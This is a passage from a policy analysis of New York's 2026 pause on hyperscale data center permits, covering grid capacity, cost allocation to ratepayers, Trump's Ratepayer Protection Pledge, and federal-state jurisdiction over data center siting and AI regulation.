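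Texas is the most obvious alternative. It has 241 planned data centers with a combined 98,633 MW, about ten times New York's total. But many of these projects are competing for grid connections. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, was evaluating more than 474 GW of requests in August, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026). The pause Abbott ordered that month required regulators to finish auditing every data center in the queue before approving any more, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). A developer who left New York in July to avoid a pause could have faced another in Texas three weeks later.

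Stream's own purchase in Texas shows how much depends on power. It agreed to pay Plug up to $76.5 million for a site there with 164 MW of grid-connection assets. Up to $26.5 million of the price depends on how much electricity ERCOT finally lets the site use, according to RBN Energy. (This isn't evidence that New York's order drove Stream away, because Plug announced the sale the day before the order and Stream kept its plans for STAMP.)

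Of the other states Trump named, Arizona has paused new sales tax exemptions. Alabama and Florida have both offered tax breaks, but a tax break doesn't guarantee a grid connection or local support. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, introduced a tax on their electricity use in July. That month the developer QTS also withdrew from the Digital Gateway, a huge project in Prince William County, according to Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks*.

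Data center developers face local resistance across the country. At least 100 localities have approved their own pauses, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Connect CRE reported that community opposition stalled an estimated $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, before New York's order.

Still, developers can build in other states. In the summer TeraWulf signed a 20-year lease with the AI company Anthropic for about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky, worth roughly $19 billion in revenue. The deal doesn't seem to be a response to New York's pause, and TeraWulf is expanding in both states. But it wants to sign contracts for another 250 to 500 MW every year, and a company like that can easily put its next campus wherever it expects the least trouble.

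### A million dollars per megawatt

Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, has outlined its guidance for towns that negotiate with data center developers. The outline recommends that an operator contribute $1 million for each megawatt it expects to draw from the utility, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). The money could pay for community needs such as roads, water systems, housing, childcare, libraries or fire stations.

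A 50 MW data center would therefore contribute $50 million, or about $1.7 million a year if spread evenly over 30 years. At STAMP's ratio of jobs to power, it would have 12 or 13 permanent employees, so the fund could easily matter more to the town than the jobs.

Whether a developer could afford this depends on which costs the project includes. At STAMP's latest price of about $39 million per megawatt, a 50 MW site would cost $1.94 billion, and the contribution would add less than 3%. TeraWulf expects to spend about $9.1 million per megawatt at Lake Mariner, probably because its tenants supply the computers. At that price, the site would cost $455 million and the contribution would add 11%, which could deter a landlord.

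The formula would have given the area around STAMP $500 million for a 500 MW data center, compared with the $285 million in local payments that Stream offered over 30 years. Hodgson Russ, which advises on negotiations over such payments, says the formula's amounts are "significantly higher" than host communities usually get.

But the sales tax exemption at STAMP is worth $2.8 million per megawatt. At that rate, the owner of a 50 MW data center would save $140 million in tax while giving the community $50 million. The community would gain, mostly at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere in the state. Repealing the exemptions would probably improve New York's finances more than the fund would.

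Developers may not have to pay the full amount. The framework is guidance for negotiations, and Hodgson Russ couldn't tell whether the state would write it into regulations. The formula uses the power a company is expected to draw from the utility, so one that generated 20 MW of its 50 MW on site might owe only $30 million. That could encourage companies to bring their own power, but the town would benefit less if the power came from gas turbines nearby.

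### Would clear rules bring companies back?

Hochul argues that companies will return once New York has clear rules. In an election debate, she called her approach a "smart policy" and said, "We are pro-technology, pro-innovation," Campbell reported. Her opponent, Bruce Blakeman, said she had created "a hostile atmosphere to businesses".

Hochul's argument has some support. DC Byte thinks the industry may come to treat the pause as a short delay if the final standards are clear and consistent. Developers would know what a grid connection costs and what a town can ask for, and the state might speed up investment in the grid. Large operators had started making commitments to host communities before the order, so New York's demands wouldn't be entirely new to them.

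The moratorium's weak point is that New York could have written the rules without stopping permits. Nina Roket of the law firm Olshan told Commercial Observer that other states develop their rules while construction continues, and that uncertainty is what stops deals. In *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*, CenterState CEO, a business group in central New York, also asks for strict and enforceable standards but opposes a prohibition. Hochul's best answer is that projects approved in the meantime would escape the new rules, and a data center can last for decades. Requests in the queue total 12 GW, about 30% of the state's existing grid capacity, so approving projects before the rules are ready could be expensive.

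Clear rules might also make New York less attractive if complying with them is expensive. Developers would compare the cost of power, the community contribution and the possible loss of tax exemptions with what other states offer. New York can probably charge developers more for sites near New York City, where customers are, than for sites upstate, where most of the big proposals are and developers have less reason to choose New York over Kentucky.

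STAMP may provide an early test. Stream has to decide whether to complete its purchase by 31 March 2027, probably before the state finishes its study.

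## Who should supply and pay for the electricity?

Trump and Hochul agree that data centers should pay for their own electricity. That cost includes the wires and substations that connect a data center to the grid and the power plants that supply it. New York already makes developers pay for many of the wires, but it has no good system for making sure there are enough power plants, and it has little power to spare.

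### How a data center joins the grid

A developer that wants more than 10 MW from New York's high-voltage grid, or more than 80 MW from local lines, has to join a queue at NYISO, the grid operator. NYISO studies whether the new demand would overload power lines or otherwise make the high-voltage system less reliable. Once a NYISO committee approves the study, the developer negotiates a connection agreement with the local utility, and the two work out which upgrades the site needs and who pays for them. NYISO doesn't sign the agreement and can't reject the data center.

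The *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) from NYISO's market monitoring unit (MMU), which reviews NYISO's wholesale markets, describes several gaps in this process. NYISO's study doesn't require any upgrades, and it doesn't check whether the state will have enough power plants for all its new large customers combined. If a project would leave the grid short of power, NYISO has no formal way to warn the state and local officials who decide on it.

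The MMU also worries that a bitcoin mine might pass the study because it plans to shut down when demand peaks, then later become a data center that runs all day. It is unclear whether anyone would have to study the site again. TeraWulf, for example, has moved from bitcoin mining to AI computing.

### Why most of the requests will probably come to nothing

On 1 May 2026 the queue held 51 requests totaling 12,670 MW, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026). The requests include chip factories, hydrogen plants and other manufacturing as well as data centers, though people often attribute the full "12 GW" to data centers. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) more accurately attributes it to large power users "including data centers".

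The queue grew from six projects with 1,045 MW in 2022 to 29 projects with 6,055 MW in July 2025, and it has doubled since then. But NYISO expects the projects now in the queue to use at most about 2,880 MW by 2040, less than a quarter of what they have requested. In 2025, it expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW by 2035. The forecast hasn't risen with the queue, so NYISO evidently doubts that most of the new projects will go ahead.

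Some of the requested power may never be needed, because a company can ask for power at several sites and build at only one. Many requests in Texas appear to be "phantom" loads of this kind, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Other projects fail to get permits or financing. Only one of New York's 51 projects was under construction in May, and 20 were still waiting for NYISO to start its study. Over the past decade, large customers totaling only about 500 MW have started using power in the state, most of them cryptocurrency mines.

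Since 2019, 106 electricity supply projects totaling 14,285 MW have finished the connection process run by NYISO, New York's grid operator, but only 14 of them, totaling 4,561 MW, are under construction.

The grid could run short of power if NYISO ignores speculative data centers and developers build them. If NYISO plans for them and they are never built, it may have kept old plants open or paid for new ones that nobody needed. The MMU points out that ratepayers would bear that cost. It wants NYISO to report how much new demand each part of the grid can take, and to leave data centers to arrange their own supply.

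### How much power does New York have to spare?

The state's actual peak demand in 2025 was 31,405 MW, according to NYISO. If every customer in the queue connected and ran at full power, they would add about 40% to that. The 2,880 MW that NYISO forecasts would add about 9%.

Even 9% is a lot for New York right now. In summer 2026 the state expected to have only 417 MW to spare at peak demand under normal conditions, less than Stream's proposed 500 MW data center at STAMP would use. Since 2019 the state has lost 4.4 GW of capacity to plant closures and added only 2.9 GW. Many of the remaining gas and oil plants are more than 50 years old and break down more often.

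NYISO's latest ten-year assessment, dated 17 November 2026, identifies the first statewide shortage. The state would be about 225 MW short in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036 (Walton, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, 2026). New York City would run short a year before the state as a whole. By summer 2036, the city's shortage could last 15 hours in a row (Headwaters Wire, *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033*, 2026).

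The assessment assumes that 1,700 MW of new data centers and 1,000 MW of new industry will connect, and that 1,471 MW of power plants will close. Data centers are therefore a big part of the shortage, but not its only cause. If all the new data centers cut their use when demand peaked, the statewide shortage in 2036 would fall from 1,850 MW to 850 MW. *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* (2026) also highlighted this result, which suggests that the state could eliminate more than half of its 2036 shortage without building anything.

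Getting data centers to cut their electricity use may be difficult. According to the MMU, most of the large customers in the queue don't plan to reduce their use at peak times or to build power plants on site. NYISO also thinks many data centers have little room to cut back, because their customers need them to run constantly.

Winter makes the problem worse because gas suppliers put homes first in very cold weather. Power plants can then struggle to get fuel just as electric heating pushes up demand. When Winter Storm Fern hit in January 2026, New York burned more oil to make up for scarce gas and snow-covered solar panels. *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency* (2026) linked this fuel problem to the growth of factories and data centers upstate.

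### What an upgrade does to household bills

Suppose a utility serves a million households and spends $300 million a year on its grid, so each household pays $300. A new data center would use 10% of the electricity that the utility delivers. It needs a $200 million upgrade, which the utility will pay off at $10 million a year for 20 years. (The example ignores interest and the cost of the electricity itself.)

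| | Data center pays per year | Each household pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center arrives | $0 | $300 |
| Data center pays for the whole upgrade | $40 million | $270 |
| All customers share the upgrade | $31 million | $279 |
| All customers share the upgrade, then the data center closes | $0 | $310 |

Household bills fall in both cases where the data center keeps running, because it pays a tenth of the cost of the existing grid. Making the data center pay for the upgrade saves each household another $9. The bigger danger is that the data center closes early or uses much less power than it asked for, leaving households to pay for equipment they don't need.

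In this example, if the upgrade cost more than about $670 million, sharing the cost would also raise household bills, even with the data center running.

In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) makes the optimistic argument that a utility's rates should fall when its sales grow faster than its costs. But Burgess, who works for the consultancy Current Energy Group, warns that some utilities calculate new rates from old sales figures and updated costs. In the example, such a utility might keep charging households $300 after the data center started paying its share.

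NYISO says New York's connection process already makes developers generally pay for the upgrades they need. But a data center that has paid for its own substation can still raise its neighbors' bills, because extra demand raises the price of electricity for everyone when supply is tight.

### Have data centers raised bills?

The best evidence that data centers have raised customers' bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for a region that stretches from Virginia to Illinois. PJM holds capacity auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion, or 40%, of the $16.4 billion total in the December 2025 auction, according to PJM's market monitor (Utility Dive, 2026). That includes data centers that PJM had forecast but that didn't exist yet, so customers can pay for a data center's demand before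 it opens.

In *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, Chilsen (2026) puts the cost to consumers at $29.4 billion over recent auctions. Chilsen writes for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group that campaigned for tougher rules.

Companies are building few new power plants in PJM, even though high prices are supposed to persuade them to. PJM's auction for 2028/29 reached the price cap for the third year running and still fell 6,831 MW short of what the region needs, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. Only 525 MW of the supply came from new plants or improvements to old ones.

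New York has its own capacity market and far fewer data centers. The large customers that started up over the past decade total 500 MW, less than 2% of peak demand, so they can't explain much of the rise in New Yorkers' bills so far. The utility National Grid mainly blames the cost of modernizing its grid to meet new demand, according to Energy Central's *New York Utility Says Queue for Large Power Users Has Tripled*. Parts of that grid are nearly a century old. NYISO also noticed higher costs after a state pollution rule closed some old plants that ran at peak times.

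Hochul's claim that data centers "threatened to hike up" bills is therefore a forecast, and PJM's experience makes it reasonable. *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reported that ICF, a consulting company, expects growing electricity demand to raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030.

The pause can't fully protect New Yorkers from this. The state buys electricity from neighboring regions, and NYISO expects them to have less to sell as their own demand grows. A data center that moved from New York to Pennsylvania, which is part of PJM, would still compete for some of the same power.

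### Trump's remedy: the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March.

Companies that sign the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades they need. They also promise to pay for the power and equipment that a utility provides for them even if they don't use it, which would protect households if a data center closed early. The other two commitments are to hire and train local workers and to share backup generators during shortages "whenever possible".

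As written, the pledge covers the cost of both power lines and power plants, which is more than most states require. But it has no penalty for violations and assigns no agency to check compliance. It also leaves companies to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates with utilities and state governments. Companies and regulators could easily disagree about the full cost of a data center's power, especially when the data center raises prices across a region.

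Trump used stronger language in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), declaring that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs won't raise household electricity costs. A household whose bill went up anyway would have no obvious way to enforce that guarantee.

On 23 July, eight days after attacking Hochul, Trump expanded the pledge at an event at the Environmental Protection Agency. The White House said that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers, Boak and Daly reported. The governors were all Republicans. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont declined (States Newsroom, *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers*, 2026). Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them (Guillén, *Trump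 expands data center power price pledge*, 2026).

The EPA (2026) said the pledge would now cover 80% of power delivered to American homes and businesses. This figure seems to describe how many customers the participating utilities and states serve, and it doesn't show that data centers have paid for anything yet. Trump went further at the event and said that families' electricity bills "will actually come down", because data centers would have power left over to sell.

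Whether a governor signed also indicates little about how well the state protects its customers. DeSantis didn't sign, but he had approved a law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Abbott signed, then paused new data center approvals in Texas a few weeks later.

Some state officials want to be able to enforce the promises. When Duke Energy joined the pledge, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it to turn the pledge into binding protection for customers (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*). In California, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, complained that technology companies were signing the pledge while opposing state legislation that would hold them to it. Brookings also argued that protection for ratepayers cannot remain voluntary.

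The pledge could still matter if regulators build it into their rules. PJM has proposed that, starting in June 2027, new customers of 50 MW or more that don't bring their own supply would lose power first in heat waves and cold snaps. They could ask for compensation, but Chilsen notes that, in PJM's view, companies that signed the pledge must waive it. The plan was awaiting federal approval in August.

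In Congress, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 to 0 in July, and the full House passed it in September. The committee's version would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for their own electricity and infrastructure, but regulators could decide not to. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

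### Hochul's remedy: a pause, then rules

The Public Service Commission is working on Hochul's rules, under which data centers would supply their own power or pay a premium. Months before the pause, officials were worried that the cost of serving large customers would shift to everyone else, according to RTO Insider's *N.Y. Pursues Large Load Interconnection Reform* (2026).

State rules would be much easier to enforce than the pledge. The commission regulates utilities' rates, so it could require a data center to agree to pay a deposit, a minimum monthly bill or a higher rate before the utility connects it.

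However, nobody knows how high New York's premium would be or what it would pay for. A premium that covered only wires and substations would do little about the shortage of power plants. If it also covered new power plants, the state would have to make sure that someone built them, which it has so far struggled to do even for projects that have finished their connection studies.

Gas turbines are the obvious way to generate power on site for a data center that runs all day, but they would compete for fuel in winter and pollute the air nearby. Large turbines would probably also need one of the paused air permits.

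The MMU suggests a cheaper approach, in which data centers that agree to cut their use at peak times would connect faster and at lower cost than those that want guaranteed power. A company that later wanted to switch to guaranteed power would need another study. NYISO's figures suggest that flexible use at peak times could be worth 1,000 MW by 2036.

New York could adopt any of these rules from other states without a moratorium. According to Boak and Daly, dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions have moved to make data centers pay for their electricity, including new power plants and grid upgrades. *States move to adopt data center rules* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that Texas adopted rules in July requiring large data centers to stay connected during brief grid disturbances, because some large customers had suddenly disconnected. Pennsylvania now makes data centers report their electricity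 and water use, with fines of $10,000 a day. Michigan's governor, like Trump, asks developers to sign a pledge, but hers lists state laws and regulators' orders they must already follow.

The best energy argument for the pause is that New York has so little spare power that one or two big data centers could use it all. Companies can also build data centers faster than anyone can build a large power plant. But NYISO doesn't expect a statewide shortage until 2033, and many requests for grid connections will disappear even without the pause. The pause also addresses an electricity problem indirectly, by stopping environmental permits, and a limit on new grid connections would be more precise.

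Hochul's plan is better than Trump's on enforcement. Trump's would let companies keep building, but New Yorkers would have to trust them to pay.

### Pipelines, wind farms and reactors

Washington and New York have also spent years blocking each other's preferred sources of energy, and both have contributed to the state's shortage.

Trump wants more gas. New York had refused water permits for two gas pipelines planned by the company Williams: the Constitution pipeline, from Pennsylvania into upstate New York, and the Northeast Supply Enhancement, which would run under New York Harbor. Williams revived both in 2025 with Trump's support. FERC, the federal energy regulator, renewed its approval of the harbor pipeline that August, and New York granted its permits in November. Williams withdrew its state application for the Constitution pipeline the same month.

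The harbor pipeline is meant mainly for heating customers in New York City and on Long Island, so it won't directly supply a data center in Genesee County, though it could ease winter competition for gas downstate. The Constitution pipeline would have brought more gas to the region where developers want to build the largest data centers.

Hochul wants more offshore wind, and Trump has repeatedly tried to stop it. In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Empire Wind, an 810 MW project off Long Island that was already under construction. It lifted the order in May after talks with Hochul. Federal officials said she was willing to allow more gas pipelines, but she denied making a deal on any particular one.

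In December 2025 the Interior Department, citing national security, again halted Empire Wind. It also halted Sunrise Wind, which would supply New York too, and three projects elsewhere. The halt affected $25 billion of projects, and developers sued, according to news collected in January by NYSRC (2026), the council that sets the state's grid reliability rules. The same news included a judge's separate decision to strike down Trump's order blocking wind farm approvals. Courts let work on the two New York projects resume in early 2026. In May, NYSRC (2026) noted that the department had announced agreements to end three offshore wind projects.

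NYISO says three offshore wind projects totaling 1,740 MW have finished its connection process since 2019, slightly more than the 1,700 MW of data centers in its ten-year assessment. Wind farms rarely run at full capacity, so these projects couldn't supply those data centers alone. But it's hard for Trump to argue that New York should welcome data centers when his administration has tried to stop some of the state's largest new power projects.

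Hochul's critics can make a similar complaint about New York. NYISO thinks the state's clean energy policies have sped up the closure of gas plants and discouraged investment in replacements. It wants the state to modernize old gas plants as well as build more renewables.

The two governments mostly agree on nuclear power. In June 2025 Hochul told the New York Power Authority, a state-owned electricity company, to develop at least 1 GW of new nuclear capacity upstate. She raised the state's goal to 5 GW in January 2026, and the state completed its master plan in November. Trump has ordered federal regulators to license reactors faster. But NYISO calls nuclear power a "longer-term solution", so new reactors probably won't be running in time to prevent a shortage in 2033.

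The Champlain Hudson Power Express transmission line began delivering Canadian hydropower to New York City in May 2026. NYISO expects the line to help a lot in the short term but not to solve the city's electricity shortage.

### What FERC controls

FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, including NYISO's markets. New York regulates retail sales and local power lines, and decides where companies can build most power plants. Federal and state powers also overlap for gas, offshore wind and nuclear power. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines, but states can refuse them water permits. The federal government leases the seabed for offshore wind, while New York signs contracts to buy the power. A nuclear plant needs a federal safety license, but the state can choose whether to pay for one.

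Some large data centers fall on both sides of this division. They connect directly to high-voltage lines, which FERC regulates, but buy their electricity through retail sales, which states regulate. States and utilities have usually handled the connections.

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW to the transmission system. NYISO (2025) replied that the process needed improvement, but that NYISO had already begun to improve it by clarifying what developers must submit and starting to allow studies of several projects together.

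FERC has since issued a decision on data center connections (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*). In mid-November 2026, five regional grid operators responded to FERC with proposed changes to their rules (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on making customers flexible, having them bring their own supply or making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

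These ideas are close to what Hochul and the MMU want, so FERC's work could support New York's rules. It could also limit them if FERC and the state set different terms for connecting to high-voltage lines. Whether federal law would then override the state's rules is a separate legal question. Even if FERC made connections much faster, a data center covered by the pause would still need its DEC permit.

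## Had federal policy left the siting of data centers to the states?

Federal policy had mostly left siting to the states. When Trump attacked New York's pause in July 2026, his administration had spent a year speeding up federal permits for data centers and trying to stop states from regulating AI models, but its written policy let states decide where data centers go. The White House had restated that policy in March, four months before Trump told New York to reverse its decision.

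### Faster federal permits

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contains 90 actions for dozens of federal agencies, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news report *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan To Remake Grid*. The law firm Mitchell Williams quotes the plan's claim that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure fast enough.

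The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as granting a permit. The plan recommends new "categorical exclusions", which let agencies skip the detailed study for types of work that normally do little harm. It also recommends wider use of FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes their timetables. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, notes that the expanded program would cover all eligible data centers and the energy projects that serve them.

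The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), that turned many of these ideas into instructions. The order applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, and to the power lines, pipelines, power plants and chips they depend on. That threshold is twice New York's, so Hochul's moratorium can cover a 60 MW data center that is too small for the order's faster permitting.

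Some of the order's help is available on any land, including private land. Agencies must look for NEPA exclusions that could apply, and the Army must consider a simpler federal permit for data center work that affects wetlands and waterways. The EPA must change pollution rules to speed up permitting and find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. On federal land, the Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites to developers, and the Defense Department can lease space on military bases.

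The order also offers financial support, including loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, the order presumes that the aid alone doesn't trigger a NEPA review. If it qualified, Stream's $19.4 billion data center at STAMP could therefore receive almost $9.7 billion from Washington without a review, but it would still need its state permits.

Trump's order can't grant state permits because, like Hochul's, it only directs agencies that answer to the person who signed it. Trump wrote that he wanted to ease "Federal regulatory burdens", and no part of the order deals with state permits. The Action Plan's permitting advice is also for federal agencies.

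The instruction to the EPA comes closest to affecting New York. DEC issues some of its permits to meet federal clean air and water laws, so looser federal rules could mean that a project needs fewer permits. But states can usually keep their own stricter rules. Changing federal regulations is also slow and often leads to lawsuits, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* warned.

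The Action Plan did call for the government to withhold funding from states that hinder AI development, according to the same news report. Trump set out how that might work five months later.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed another executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 different state regimes would make compliance hard for AI companies, especially start-ups. He singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought might force models to give false answers.

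The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous ones, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

Trump also told two of his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override, or preempt, conflicting state AI laws. But he barred them from proposing to preempt lawful state measures on certain subjects, including child safety, a state's own use of AI, and "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

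The words after the comma most naturally mean that the advisers could still propose reforms that apply to all kinds of projects. For example, they could recommend a national deadline for all environmental permits, which might cut New York's pause short. But they couldn't recommend a law that took away states' power over data centers alone.

The exemption also covers only the proposed legislation, not the task force or the conditions on federal money. The order lists data center infrastructure among the subjects of "State AI laws", which implies that a state measure on data centers can count as an AI law. An official who wanted to penalize New York could argue that the moratorium is such a law and that it conflicts with the order's goal of "global AI dominance".

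That argument seems weak. New York's pause applies to any hyperscale data center, even one that only streams music, while the December order is mostly about what AI models do and what their developers must disclose. The Commerce Department's list was also due in March, four months before Hochul acted. Trump had told his advisers to leave this kind of measure alone, so it would be odd for the administration to sue New York over it.

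### The 2026 legislative framework

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would not be allowed to regulate AI development or punish developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. They also could not unduly restrict people from using AI for things that are legal without it.

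Congress would not preempt "State zoning laws, including state authorities, to determine the placement of AI infrastructure". Government Technology, a news site for public officials, took this to mean that states would keep unrestricted zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes.

The framework's wording fits New York's pause less well than the December order's does. The pause stops certain environmental permits wherever the site is, so it isn't a zoning law. The phrase "including state authorities" might extend the exemption to any power a state uses to decide where data centers go, or it might only mean state bodies that do zoning. The framework also protects states' power to enforce "laws of general applicability". That should cover New York's ordinary air and water rules, but the pause singles out data centers.

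An opponent of the pause could also cite the framework's section on communities, which refers to "AI development, including data infrastructure buildout". If "AI development" means the same thing in the section on preemption, the framework's position would be that states should not regulate data center construction except through zoning.

This is probably loose drafting. The framework would keep states out of AI development on the grounds that such development is "inherently interstate", a description that fits an AI model better than a data center in Genesee County. If the White House had wanted Congress to end state construction pauses, it could have asked for that directly. Instead it asked Congress to speed up federal permits so that developers could build or buy their own power supply, and to protect households from higher electricity costs.

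In any case, the framework consists of recommendations. It has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

### Models and buildings

The administration's case for national rules is stronger for AI models than for data centers. A company usually offers the same model everywhere, so a rule in Colorado can change the answers that people get in Ohio. But a data center's noise, diesel exhaust and water use mostly affect people nearby.

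| State measure | What it regulates | December 2025 order | March 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | AI models | Trump criticizes it by name | Congress would override it if it imposes undue burdens |
| A zoning rule that keeps data centers out of a district | Location of buildings | Exempt from the proposed override | Exempt |
| New York's ordinary air and water permits | Pollution and water use by any facility | Not an AI law | Probably exempt |
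| New York's pause | Permits for hyperscale data centers | Exempt, apart from general permitting reforms | Probably exempt, but not a zoning law |

The line between state siting decisions and federal concerns isn't always clear. Electricity markets cross state borders, so a data center in one state can raise prices in another. A state could also slow AI development without passing any law about models, by refusing to allow the data centers that AI needs.

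An earlier proposal in Congress to block state AI laws defined an "artificial intelligence system" to include hardware and utilities. The Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, argued that this definition seemed to cover data centers. The exemptions in the December order and the March framework make it much harder to read Trump's own proposals that way.

### Can Trump's demand fit this policy?

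Trump's description of the pause as "a terrible decision" is in little tension with the framework, because a president can leave a decision to the states and still disagree with what a state decides. His demand that New York change its policy "IMMEDIATELY" is harder to reconcile with it. Under his own administration's recommendations, New York would be free to refuse, at least if the exemption for placing AI infrastructure covers the pause.

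The administration doesn't seem to have explained this directly. It came closest in November, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the president respects local decisions to reject data centers and that the industry still had plenty of room to grow. EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026) reported the remarks alongside a count by the elections website Ballotpedia, which found that majorities had favored tighter limits in at least 46 of roughly 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026.

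Hassett was talking about communities, while New York's pause is statewide. So the administration could say it respects a town that refuses a data center but objects when a state stops a town that wants one. Genesee County's development agency made a similar complaint about the Legislature's bill. That position would be coherent, but the framework protects state as well as local decisions about placement.

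Trump's other remarks suggest that he relied mainly on persuasion. Eight days after he attacked Hochul, he told technology companies, "You have to convince your communities how great these things are," according to Raw Story's *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints* (2026). On 31 August he posted that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". He also warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame," Basu reported in *Let data reign* (2026). Though his language was harsh, Trump treated the decision in these remarks as one for the communities to make.

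At least one supporter of data centers wanted Trump to go further. *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026), published on 10 November, argued that he already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums and should use them quickly. In September, the libertarian magazine Reason had argued that federalism (the division of power between Washington and the states), rather than preemption, would save data centers. But it noted that data centers still seemed to have some support in Washington and that Congress had overridden some local zoning rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

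### Bills in Congress

Congress could change the policy in either direction. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause AI data centers nationwide that use more than 20 MW at peak and have high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. It would also cover facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, according to Brookings.

Their bill would take siting decisions away from the states more completely than anything Trump has proposed. Alabama couldn't approve a new AI data center above the threshold even if the whole state wanted it. The bill also uses a pause on construction to regulate AI itself, since the pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. New York's pause depends on a study of energy, water and other local effects.

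The national moratorium has had little support. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that it was "not on the table" as the House Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on data center legislation. Many members of both parties worry about falling behind China. But in June the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, unexpectedly called for a nationwide moratorium of his own. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* quotes him dismissing the committee's energy bills as "not nearly enough". His support matters more than most members' because he is in line to lead the committee if Democrats win a majority.

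A bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. It was still a proposal when Reason mentioned it at the start of September, and it would do little about New York's pause. A developer that stayed off the grid could avoid NYISO's queue, but a large gas plant on site would probably still need an air permit from DEC.

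Most of the other bills are about costs and resources. Besides the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed in September, they include several proposals in the Senate:

- Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Jon Husted of Ohio, both Republicans, have each proposed writing Trump's voluntary pledge on electricity costs into law.
- Senators Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, have a bill to encourage data centers to recycle water.
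- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act to protect other customers' electricity rates. Davidson and Portuondo, in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*, called it one of the more aggressive bills.

Progress has been slow. In May most proposals were stuck in committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. Britt supports turning the pledge into law but told Semafor that companies should go ahead without waiting for Congress. Even after the House vote in September, critics of data centers wanted more but saw no obvious next step, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

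Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, drafted the Local Control Protection Act, which would make it easier for towns to refuse data centers by limiting companies' ability to sue municipalities that reject their applications. Developers would also have to sign a binding agreement on community benefits or lose federal tax incentives. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) reported on the bill in June, a month before Trump blamed the "Radical Left" for New York's pause.

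## Could Washington override the pause?

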